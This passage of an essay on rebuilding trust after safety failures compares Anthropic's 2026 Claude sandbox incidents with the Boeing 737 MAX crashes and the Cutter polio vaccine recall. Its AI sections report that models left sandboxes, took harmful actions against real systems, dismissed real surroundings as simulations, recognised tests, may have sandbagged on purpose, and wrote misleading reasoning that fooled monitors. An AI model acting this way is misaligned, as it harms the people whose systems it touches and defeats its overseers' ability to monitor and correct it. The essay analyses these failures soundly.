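To look for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. People could not have reviewed all of these themselves, since at one minute each they would have taken one person working 2,000 hours a year about 77 years. Claude reviewed them instead and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

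That result depends on how reliable the reviewer is. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The newer software that blocks escapes as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

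Some of the precautions also reduce the evidence available. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access. This was sensible, but a model that dismisses a test as a simulation is least likely to be right when the test uses the real internet. Stopping such tests therefore risks a hot stove effect, in which avoiding something after a bad experience also prevents learning more about it.

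### Fewer harmful actions in newer models

Anthropic then tested its models in simulated versions of the incidents. In one test, the only solution to a cybersecurity exercise lay outside the permitted area. In another, models doing ordinary programming work could not finish without trying to leave their *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment.

| Model, from older to newer | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave the sandbox |
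|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But they did no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7 on severely harmful actions, so part of the improvement brought them back to the level of earlier models. Anthropic warns against ranking the models too precisely, because the results depend on details of the automated tester, which tries to provoke bad behaviour.

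These percentages also can't be read as accident rates, because Anthropic does not know how often a model meets such conditions in ordinary use. If the conditions arose once in 10,000 tasks, a model that acted harmfully in 82% of those cases would do serious harm about once in 12,000 tasks. At 33%, it would do so about once in 30,000.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That is a large improvement, but a single test is a weak basis for trust. Mythos 5.1, for example, never tried to leave the sandbox in the programming test but took severely harmful actions in a third of the cybersecurity runs.

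### When a model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of scenarios. It misbehaves at rate a when it suspects one and at rate b when it does not. The measured rate m is then

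m = s·a + (1 − s)·b

The tester knows m but needs b to predict how the model will behave when it thinks its actions are real. If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, a is zero and b = m / (1 − s). The table applies this formula to the measured 3.1%, with assumed values for s.

| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Highest possible rate when it does not |
|---|---|
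| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 31% |

Suspicion could explain most of the improvement on Mythos 5's 39% in the last row. But b could also be zero, if the model misbehaved only when it thought nothing was at stake.

The earlier tests offer some support for this more comforting reading. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had written that their surroundings were simulated. The surroundings were in fact simulated, so the models might do less harm to real people than their scores suggest.

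However, Mythos 5 had written the same thing during the real attack, when it was wrong. A model with biased reasoning may conclude that its surroundings are fake because this lets it finish the task. In about a quarter of its harmful runs in the simulated exercise, Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation when unsure, because they are trained largely in simulations. Suspecting a simulation can therefore make a model look safer in tests but more dangerous in real systems.

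Sorting the results by whether a model mentioned being tested helps only if models say when they suspect a test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect. The company also thinks a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to reduce the monitoring it faces.

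More tests of the same kind would not solve this. The formula for a clean record assumes that test runs resemble real ones, but a model that recognises when it is being tested may pass a thousand tests without showing how it behaves elsewhere.

Researchers replayed the Opus 4.7 incident, changing one detail at a time to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Without changes, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of runs. Adding a record showing that the business was long established barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a firm instruction from the user cut it to zero. For this model, permission mattered far more than whether the target was real. This supports the new rule that testers must state limits as instructions, though a replay is still artificial.

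A secure sandbox avoids the problem because it contains the model even when the model is wrong about its surroundings. Anthropic thinks properly isolated environments would have prevented all four incidents. Isolation removes the need to trust the model, but many customers want Claude because it can work on their live systems.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining catastrophic harm. Its listed limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than researchers think. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the report's safeguards.

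In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) similarly judged that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They did not base this judgement on the safeguards or on alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and that Anthropic's methods might not have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

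METR's main reason for calm is that the models' abilities are limited, and that reason weakens with each new Claude model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The wholesaler's forecasting tool, by contrast, would have become easier to trust with every clean run.

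In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

### How independent the reviewers were

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, but they worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's own report. METR received much more information for its later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but could publish less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most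 informative.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that not publishing the details made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing them would have helped competitors to speed up too. His argument is reasonable, but without the details outsiders have to trust METR, when they might otherwise have judged the evidence themselves.

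Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, the group is small, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* doubts that METR's team of six can audit a leading AI company, noting that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

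METR's record suggests that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because it can only publish its criticism, while California could suspend Cruise's permits until the company explained itself.

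Anthropic has also given METR wide access to staff and transcripts for a separate investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. This access matters because the company's own first explanation was wrong. Anthropic found the fourth incident, which its internal search had missed, while gathering transcripts for METR.

### Doubts among staff and the evidence on customers

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and said many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes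 hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors, which would weaken one of the main ways of studying the July incidents.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that meant giving something up, and that it had already delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The four incidents support this claim, since they all happened in tests that Anthropic runs before release.

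Anonymous sources cannot show how common these doubts are, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But in September, Fortune (2026) had reported a similar warning from a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and said that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. These doubts are also mostly about future models, so fixing Mythos 5's faults would not remove them.

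There is less evidence of how customers and governments responded. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, but Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported this in March, months before the disclosures. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models in early September to answer criticism of their cost, data sharing and readiness to refuse requests. Those complaints suggest that some customers wanted to use the models more freely. Neither report shows that a customer or government reduced its reliance on Claude because of the incidents. Total sales would be a poor test of this, because rapid growth elsewhere could hide reduced use by the customers with most to lose from a break-in.

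## The Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after automatic software forced their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people, and Boeing was slow to regain trust in the plane. US airlines could not fly it for 20 months, and the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, took about seven years to hand back all the inspection authority it had taken from Boeing. By comparison, Anthropic restarted its cybersecurity tests about a month after disclosing that its models had broken into real systems.

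### How MCAS contributed to the crashes

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains how it worked. Two sensors, one on each side of the plane, measure the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. When the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

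MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, the software pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots had pulled it back up. It moved the stabiliser without indicating that the reading might be wrong, although a comparison with the second sensor could have shown a fault. An alert was supposed to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most MAX planes, and Boeing kept delivering them after it learned of the problem.

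The day before the first crash, a Lion Air mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to the plane. On the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the following day's crew did not know about it. They countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off. In the second crash, MCAS activated four times before an Ethiopian Airlines plane came down six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa.

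Investigators disagreed about how much to blame factors other than MCAS. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the Indonesian investigators criticised the reliance on one sensor and Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds. They listed nine contributing factors in total (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS as the only probable cause, but American investigators wanted the crew's handling of the emergency included too, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. The dispute matters more for Boeing's reputation than for the repair, since everyone agreed that a false reading had set off MCAS.

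### What Boeing kept from the FAA and pilots

Boeing had evidence that its assumption about pilots was wrong. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidance, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but did not tell the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and no rule required it to.

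In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might mean more work to certify the plane and train its pilots. In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

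The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. But the internal documents are hard to explain by lack of ability alone, so the crashes exposed a failure of integrity as well as competence. Boeing later told Congress that the whole industry had shared its assumptions about pilots. This reply fits neither the apologies nor the denials in the experiments described earlier. The concealment also made Boeing's assurances that its repair worked less credible.

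### Too much trust after the first crash

The first crash barely reduced reliance on the MAX. The FAA sent airlines an emergency directive, and they kept flying the plane for more than four months. The FAA was slow to act even after the second crash, on 10 March 2019. The next day it told other countries that it had no data to act on, but by 12 March China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the plane.

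On 13 March Boeing showed FAA officials the overlaid flight paths of the two planes and described a part from the wreckage which showed that the wing flaps had been up, the only position in which MCAS operates. The FAA grounded the MAX that afternoon. Other regulators had already grounded it until they had evidence that it was safe, but the FAA had first wanted evidence of a common fault.

A rough calculation suggests that the others had the better argument. Suppose the MAX fleet had made 500,000 flights by then, and that a sound modern airliner has a fatal crash once in five million flights. The expected number of crashes is then 0.1. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, and of two or more is 1 − e^(−0.1)(1 + 0.1), or about 0.5%. Bad luck could plausibly explain one crash but was very unlikely to explain two, even before anyone compared the flight paths.

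The statistics do not justify keeping the 737 MAX in service after the first crash, because engineers could already see that one broken sensor could set off MCAS. Organisations can also do harm by distrusting a system too little after a visible failure, and in this case 157 more people died.

### When the repair was really finished

Boeing appeared to have a fix quickly. The House Committee cites a press report from 18 April 2019, 39 days after the second crash, which said the MCAS update was ready for certification. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States, which is the figure Flightradar24 gives, and longer in Europe and China.

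| Step | Date | Months after the US grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Press report that the MCAS update is ready for certification | April 2019 | 1 |
| FAA publishes its proposed requirements for a return | August 2020 | 17 |
| United States ends the grounding | November 2020 | 20 |
| European Union ends its grounding | January 2021 | 22 |
| Chinese regulator accepts the changes | December 2021 | 33 |
| Passenger flights resume in China | January 2023 | 46 |

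In the about 19 months after April 2019, Boeing and its reviewers found one fault after another. This suggests that the fix was not ready that April, and that executives and regulators had reason to keep distrusting the plane.

| Reported | Fault | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Weakened tracks for the movable panels on the front of the wing, on up to 178 MAX planes | A supplier's manufacturing |
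| January 2020 | Flight computers did not start properly on a test plane with the new software | The repair itself |
| By February 2020 | Wires too close together in about 12 places, which could cost pilots control of the stabiliser | Design |
| February 2020 | Rags, tools and other debris in about half of the undelivered planes Boeing inspected | Factory work |
| March 2020 | Sensors not approved for the cockpit display system, on 173 planes | Choice of parts |
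| April 2020 | Two more software faults, one of which could make the stabiliser move on its own | Flight computer software |
| June 2020 | Damaged foil that was meant to shield the engine wiring | Factory work |

The computers had started normally in simulators, and Boeing discovered only on a real plane that its new software could stop them from starting. Accepting the repair in April 2019 would therefore have been a mistake. The repair took until at least the summer of 2020. After the August proposal, the US grounding lasted about three more months, including 45 days for public comment. Distrust was therefore warranted for most of the US grounding.

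However, some of the faults would not have grounded a trusted plane. The weak tracks also affected 133 planes of the previous 737 generation, and the unapproved sensors affected 618. The FAA ordered inspections for the tracks and sought fines over both problems, but it let the older planes keep flying. They had a long service record, whereas the MAX had crashed twice in under two years. A stricter standard for the MAX was reasonable, but it means the number of faults makes each one seem more dangerous than it was.

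Boeing also argued against moving the wires, but the FAA refused to leave them as they were. Although the risk was remote, a wiring fault might disable control of the stabiliser, and an exception was hard to justify on a model that had already crashed twice.

Europe's regulator had good reason to take two months longer than the FAA to clear the MAX. Foreign regulators had largely relied on FAA approvals, and the crashes had shown that the FAA did not fully understand MCAS when it certified the plane, so distrust of Boeing had spread to the FAA. China's delay is harder to attribute to the plane's condition. Its regulator accepted the changes to the plane in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the MAX until 13 months later. The pandemic had reduced air travel and relations with the United States were tense, so those 13 months are a poor measure of distrust.

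Regulators had to judge the MAX by examining its design and testing its parts, because a sufficient flying record would have taken too long to build. Showing with 95% confidence that a plane crashes less than once in five million flights requires 15 million flights without a crash. At four flights a day each, the 387 MAX planes in service in March 2019 would have needed more than 26 years to complete them. Examination and testing could be done while the planes were on the ground, so the grounding did not produce the hot stove effect, in which avoiding something after a bad experience stops people from gathering evidence about it.

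### Why the FAA took over the final check

Every new plane needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA normally lets selected Boeing employees issue these certificates on its behalf. A separate type certificate covers each model's design.

The House Committee gives reasons to doubt the arrangement in which Boeing employees represented the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". The committee also found four cases in the MAX programme in which such employees had failed to represent the FAA's interests. In one case, an employee questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated MCAS activations but never told the FAA.

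In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the larger 787 because of production faults. FAA inspectors now had to approve each of these planes before delivery, which was a heavy burden. The inspections dealt with only part of the problem, because the MCAS fault was in the approved design and an inspector who checked each new MAX against that design would have passed them all.

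The FAA's check of each new MAX could catch factory mistakes, but not reliably. On 5 January 2024 a *door plug*, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that hold it in place. Boeing had delivered the plane a few months earlier, when the FAA was issuing the certificates for every new MAX. The cabin wall would have hidden the place where the bolts belonged by the time of a final inspection.

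### How the door plug restarted the clock

Nobody died in the Alaska accident, but it gave the FAA a new reason to distrust Boeing just over three years after the MAX had returned to service. The accident had nothing to do with MCAS. The FAA now doubted whether Boeing's factory assembled planes properly, and better flight software could not resolve that doubt.

The FAA limited production to 38 MAX planes a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (Yamat and Funk, 2025) reports that the agency raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, 21 months after the January 2024 accident. The FAA did not relax its supervision of the factories at the same time (Fortune, 2025).

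A limit on production costs a manufacturer nothing when it cannot build that many planes anyway, but it can be expensive once the factory is ready to build more. Boeing had roughly 4,850 unfilled MAX orders in September 2026. Delivering them would take about ten and a half years at 38 planes a month, or about nine and a half at 42.

The FAA returned the final check to Boeing in two steps. From 29 September 2025, it allowed Boeing to issue certificates for some MAX and 787 planes, alternating weeks with the agency (FAA, 2025). It restored the authority for all planes of both types from 20 July 2026, because eight months of data had shown comparable production quality in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when the FAA did (FAA, 2026).

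The wholesaler's board in the invented example could have learned from this arrangement. The two sets of inspectors worked on planes from the same factories over the same months, so a large difference in their findings would have suggested a difference between the inspectors rather than the planes. The arrangement also let Boeing rebuild its record while the FAA still issued the certificates in half of the weeks.

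The comparison could not reveal rare mistakes, though. At 38 MAX planes a month, Boeing's half of eight months' production would be about 150 planes. If Boeing had certified that many without missing a serious defect, the 95% upper bound on its rate of such misses would still be 3/150, or 2%. Boeing's inspectors also knew which weeks were theirs and had a strong reason to be careful while the FAA was comparing results. Anthropic faces a similar problem when language models recognise that they are being tested.

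The FAA's best argument for letting Boeing sign off finished planes again was that checking every plane had begun to keep FAA inspectors from more useful work. They can now spend more time watching earlier stages of assembly, where they might catch mistakes such as missing bolts. The agency still inspects and audits the factories, so Boeing has regained its authority but works under closer supervision than before.

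The seven years reflect production faults and the door accident as well as the two crashes, so they do not show how long the crashes alone damaged trust in the repaired plane. When the door accident happened in January 2024, Boeing had already waited more than four years for the authority and had lost the same authority over the 787 because of production faults. Boeing regained part of the authority about 20 months after the door accident and all of it after 30.

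### Slower approval for the MAX 7, MAX 10 and 777X

The crashes also changed how the FAA certified Boeing's next planes. The original MAX received its certificate in March 2017, within 14 months of its first flight. The MAX 7, the smallest version, first flew in March 2018 and waited more than eight years for its own. Boeing had expected approval before the end of 2022, according to The Express Tribune's *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7* (2026).

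| Aircraft | Changes or problems during certification | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MAX 7 | Flight-control software, crew alerts and a redesigned engine anti-ice system | Certified on 3 August 2026 |
| MAX 10 | Improved angle sensing and the full requirements of a 2020 safety law | Certified on 20 October 2026 |
| 777X | An engine seal that still needs changes, among other technical problems | Not certified |

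Distrust explains only part of the MAX 7's delay. The FAA (2026) required a new anti-ice system because the old one could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. But the agency also reviewed or performed much of the work on flight controls, crew alerts and safety assessments itself. On the original MAX, it had left that work largely to Boeing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) describes the approval as a milestone in overcoming years of safety, quality and production problems. Boeing had assembled about 30 MAX 7s before the approval, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*.

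The MAX 10, the largest version, was the first airliner to meet every requirement of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in 2020 after the crashes. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that the programme took nearly 1,000 test flights. The plane has an extra system to deal with false angle readings, and existing MAX planes must have one by October 2029. Some planes will therefore get the last improvement that followed from the Lion Air crash 11 years after it. Regulators had judged the MAX safe enough to fly without this system in 2020, so its late arrival doesn't mean that the earlier repair had failed, but it does mean that giving a single date for "the repair" can be misleading.

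The 777X, a much larger plane, should have entered service in 2020. El Cronista's *Record-setter* attributes the delay to technical problems and a tougher certification process, partly the result of closer scrutiny of Boeing. The immediate obstacle in the autumn of 2026 was an engine seal that Boeing still had to modify. Boeing could not finish the tests for long flights far from an airport until the FAA approved the change, according to the Russian news report *Долгожданные Boeing 777-9 снова задерживаются* (2026). In late November Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* said certification was heading for another delay.

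Extra scrutiny of the 777X was also spillover, but it was better founded than the spillover in experiments where people read about unrelated algorithms. Boeing designed both planes, and the same regulator had relied on Boeing's employees. The MAX's chief project engineer moved to the same job on the 777X in 2017. Nobody can say how much of the seven-year delay came from scrutiny, because closer review also helps engineers find technical faults, and a fault such as an engine seal that delays testing would have needed fixing under any regulator.

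### What passengers said and airlines did

Before either crash, a senior manager at a Boeing factory wrote that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing plane. By April 2019, the press was asking how airlines would persuade nervous passengers to board the MAX again. As the plane's return approached in 2020, many Americans told pollsters they would avoid it.

Few passengers seem to have stayed away from the MAX for good, judging by how widely airlines now use it. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX planes by the end of September 2026, according to Investing News Network's *U.S. FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, largest member of 737 MAX family*, more than six times as many as were in service when the FAA grounded them. If 2,400 of them each make four flights a day with 150 people on board, they carry about 1.4 million passengers a day.

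People who fly on the MAX do not necessarily trust it. Most people choose a flight by price and time, and may not know which aircraft they will be on until they reach the gate. An airline can also change the plane at short notice. Someone who told a pollster in 2020 that they would avoid the MAX may have since flown on it without noticing, or noticed and flown anyway because the alternative cost $200 more.

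Bookings from the first months after the MAX returned would also not show whether passengers feared it, because it came back in the middle of the pandemic, when many people were avoiding every kind of plane. A fair test would compare fares or empty seats on the same route and days between flights advertised with a MAX and flights advertised with another aircraft. If passengers feared the MAX, airlines would have to sell its seats more cheaply.

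Airlines know what they are buying, so their orders are better evidence of trust, though still imperfect. By late 2026, customers had ordered 7,350 MAX planes, including 1,555 MAX 10s ordered before that model could carry passengers. But many airlines already had pilots and mechanics trained on the 737. Switching to Airbus, the only other large maker of comparable planes, would have meant retraining them and joining another long queue, so an airline might keep an order despite doubts about the plane.

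Late delivery has become the airlines' more pressing concern with the 777X. Lufthansa will keep old four-engined Airbus A340s in service because it cannot count on its first 777X before the second quarter of 2027. Flightlevel's *Emirates verwacht eerste B777-9 pas eind 2027* reports that Emirates, which has 270 on order, expects its first at the end of 2027. Emirates' president, Tim Clark, repeated his interest in a larger version of the Airbus A350, which Airbus has not yet decided to build.

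## Polio and rotavirus vaccines after a withdrawn product

Two American vaccine programmes recovered at very different speeds after safety failures. In the spring of 1955, a new polio vaccine gave some children the disease. The government halted the national programme but began clearing vaccine for use again within a week. In 1999, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, left the market because it could cause a rare bowel obstruction. The United States had no replacement for more than six years. By comparison, US airlines could fly the Boeing 737 MAX again 20 months after its grounding.

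### How live virus survived in the polio vaccine

Manufacturers made Jonas Salk's vaccine by treating poliovirus with formaldehyde, which was meant to make the virus harmless but still able to provoke immunity. Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, in *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine*, explain why Salk thought the process itself guaranteed safety. Over about two and a half days, the amount of live virus fell a millionfold at a steady rate. If it kept falling at that rate, by the sixth day only one infectious dose would remain in 125 million cubic centimetres (cc) of vaccine, and a child received 1 cc at a time.

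After two or three days, however, too little live virus remained to track with routine measurements. Cornfield and colleagues describe a hypothetical batch in which specks of tissue shield a tiny fraction of the virus from the formaldehyde. The early measurements would be virtually the same as for a batch without specks, but one infectious dose would remain in every 50 cc no matter how long the treatment lasted.

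*The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book on the episode, lists further causes: the safety tests were insensitive, one of the three virus strains was extremely virulent, and a seemingly trivial switch to glass filters had enormous consequences.

Four early lots had failed safety tests by March 1954, a warning recorded in the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955). The manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's laboratories each had to test every lot before its use in that year's field trial. After the vaccine was licensed on 12 April 1955, officials released most lots based on the manufacturers' records and completed their own tissue tests on only about half. The records left out lots the manufacturers had discarded.

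The field trial had also used vaccine from only two companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. Vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a Californian firm, passed the tests, but the trial's success was weak evidence about Cutter's product.

### Fifteen days from licence to recall

By the evening of 26 April, officials knew of six suspected polio cases among children who had received Cutter's vaccine. The next day the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, asked Cutter to recall the vaccine, and the company notified its distributors within an hour. On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended stopping all polio vaccinations while scientists inspected the manufacturers' plants.

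Officials could sort cases by manufacturer because they knew whose vaccine each school clinic had used. The table compares polio cases among vaccinated first- and second-graders with the number expected from earlier years.

| Manufacturer | Children vaccinated | Cases reported | Cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter | 309,000 | 35 | 5 |
| Lilly | 2,514,000 | 29 | 24 |
| Parke Davis | 834,000 | 2 | 3 |
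| Pitman-Moore | 411,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Wyeth | 776,000 | 11 | 2 |

The site of paralysis also pointed to Cutter's vaccine. In 43 of 55 paralytic cases with complete records, paralysis began in the limb where the child had received Cutter's injection. Only one in ten Lilly cases began in the injected limb, which suggests that most of those children had caught polio through natural infection rather than from the vaccine.

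Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 cases linked to Cutter's vaccine, 158 of them paralytic, and 11 deaths. Of the 204 people, 79 had received the vaccine, and the others were relatives or neighbours who had caught the virus. Later counts differ, with 260 cases in *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, and 164 cases of severe paralysis and ten deaths in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

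Cutter's vaccine may not have been the only one that caused polio. On 14 May the Communicable Disease Center's *An Estimate of the Extent of the National Problem of Poliomyelitis* (1955) called the cases among people who had received Wyeth's vaccine purely coincidental. That conclusion was premature, because later cases raised strong suspicions about one Wyeth lot, although laboratories never found live virus in it.

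### A quick restart with little vaccine

On 13 May, six days after the suspension, officials cleared Parke Davis's vaccine again, and two days later they cleared Lilly's. Most of the two companies' vaccine had already been given to children, so these decisions freed only about 1.4 million cc. New safety requirements followed on 26 May, a month after the first reports from California. Between 26 May and 8 July, officials released about 1.8 million cc, compared with 10.5 million cc in the first two weeks after licensing. The comparison exaggerates the slowdown, because manufacturers had built up stocks before April. But two manufacturers were struggling to produce consistent results, and some of their lots could not have passed the proposed tests.

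The new rules required much larger samples. If a vaccine contains m live particles per cc, scattered at random, the chance that a sample of v cc contains none is e^(−mv). With five particles per litre, about five in every 1,000 injections would contain live virus, but a 500 cc sample would contain none 8% of the time. The new rules required two 500 cc tests of each virus strain and a 1,500 cc test of the final mixture. By the same formula, this vaccine would pass all these tests less than once in 100,000 attempts. The actual chance could be higher, because particles may clump together and a test may fail to detect a single particle.

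Testing larger samples cannot make up for a faulty manufacturing process. If every lot contains one live particle per litre and inspectors test 4.5 litres of each, about 1% of the lots will pass by luck, and they will be just as contaminated as the others. The lots that a manufacturer discards are therefore evidence about the ones it sells. Cornfield and colleagues proposed releasing a lot only if it belonged to an unbroken run of lots that passed. With tests of 4.5 litres, 20 consecutive passes would give about 99% confidence that no more than five of every 100,000 cc of released vaccine contained live virus.

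The government also assigned a scientist to each of the six manufacturers, expanded the office that regulated vaccines and began national surveillance of polio cases. By November, Langmuir and colleagues had found no evidence against any lot released under the new standards.

### What parents did

Neal Nathanson, one of the investigators, recalled that people began to wonder whether other vaccines were safe. Most parents nevertheless seem to have kept their confidence in the polio vaccine. NORC's *Public Attitudes Toward Polio Vaccine* (1956) reports a national survey from the summer of 1955 in which 17% of parents expressed doubts or fears about it. About half of these parents seemed to have no faith in it, and the others mostly doubted whether it was safe yet. Before 17 July, 59% of parents of children aged six to nine said their child had been vaccinated or that they expected it that year,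 compared with 72% afterwards.

About a third of adults blamed someone for the delays, but parents who did were about as likely as others to expect their children to be vaccinated.

Sirken, in *National Participation Trends, 1955-61 in the Poliomyelitis Vaccination Program*, used household surveys to measure uptake.

| Share with at least one injection | August 1957 | September 1961 |
|---|---|---|
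| Under 20 | Nearly 75% | Almost 90% |
| Under 40 | About 50% | 77% |

These figures show wide acceptance but not how quickly trust returned. Vaccine was scarce until 1957, and officials gave it to children first, so low early figures could reflect either fear or short supply. Nobody can say how many people would have accepted the vaccine without the Cutter incident.

Parents also had a strong reason to accept the vaccine, because polio was still paralysing children. Preliminary figures from New York State for 1955 showed a paralytic polio rate of 4.0 per 100,000 among vaccinated children and 20.9 among unvaccinated children. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but national figures also showed a dip in paralytic cases at ages seven and eight, the ages at which most vaccinated children had received their injections.

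Cutter's failure was one of competence. The company had followed the official guidelines, according to Treanor. A jury later found it liable for the harm but not negligent. If Cutter had knowingly hidden failed tests, officials would have had more reason to doubt the other companies' records too.

### How doctors found the risk from RotaShield

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed Wyeth's RotaShield, an oral rotavirus vaccine, in August 1998. The vaccine could cause *intussusception*, in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next and blocks it. Doctors can usually treat this with an enema or surgery, but it can be fatal if untreated.

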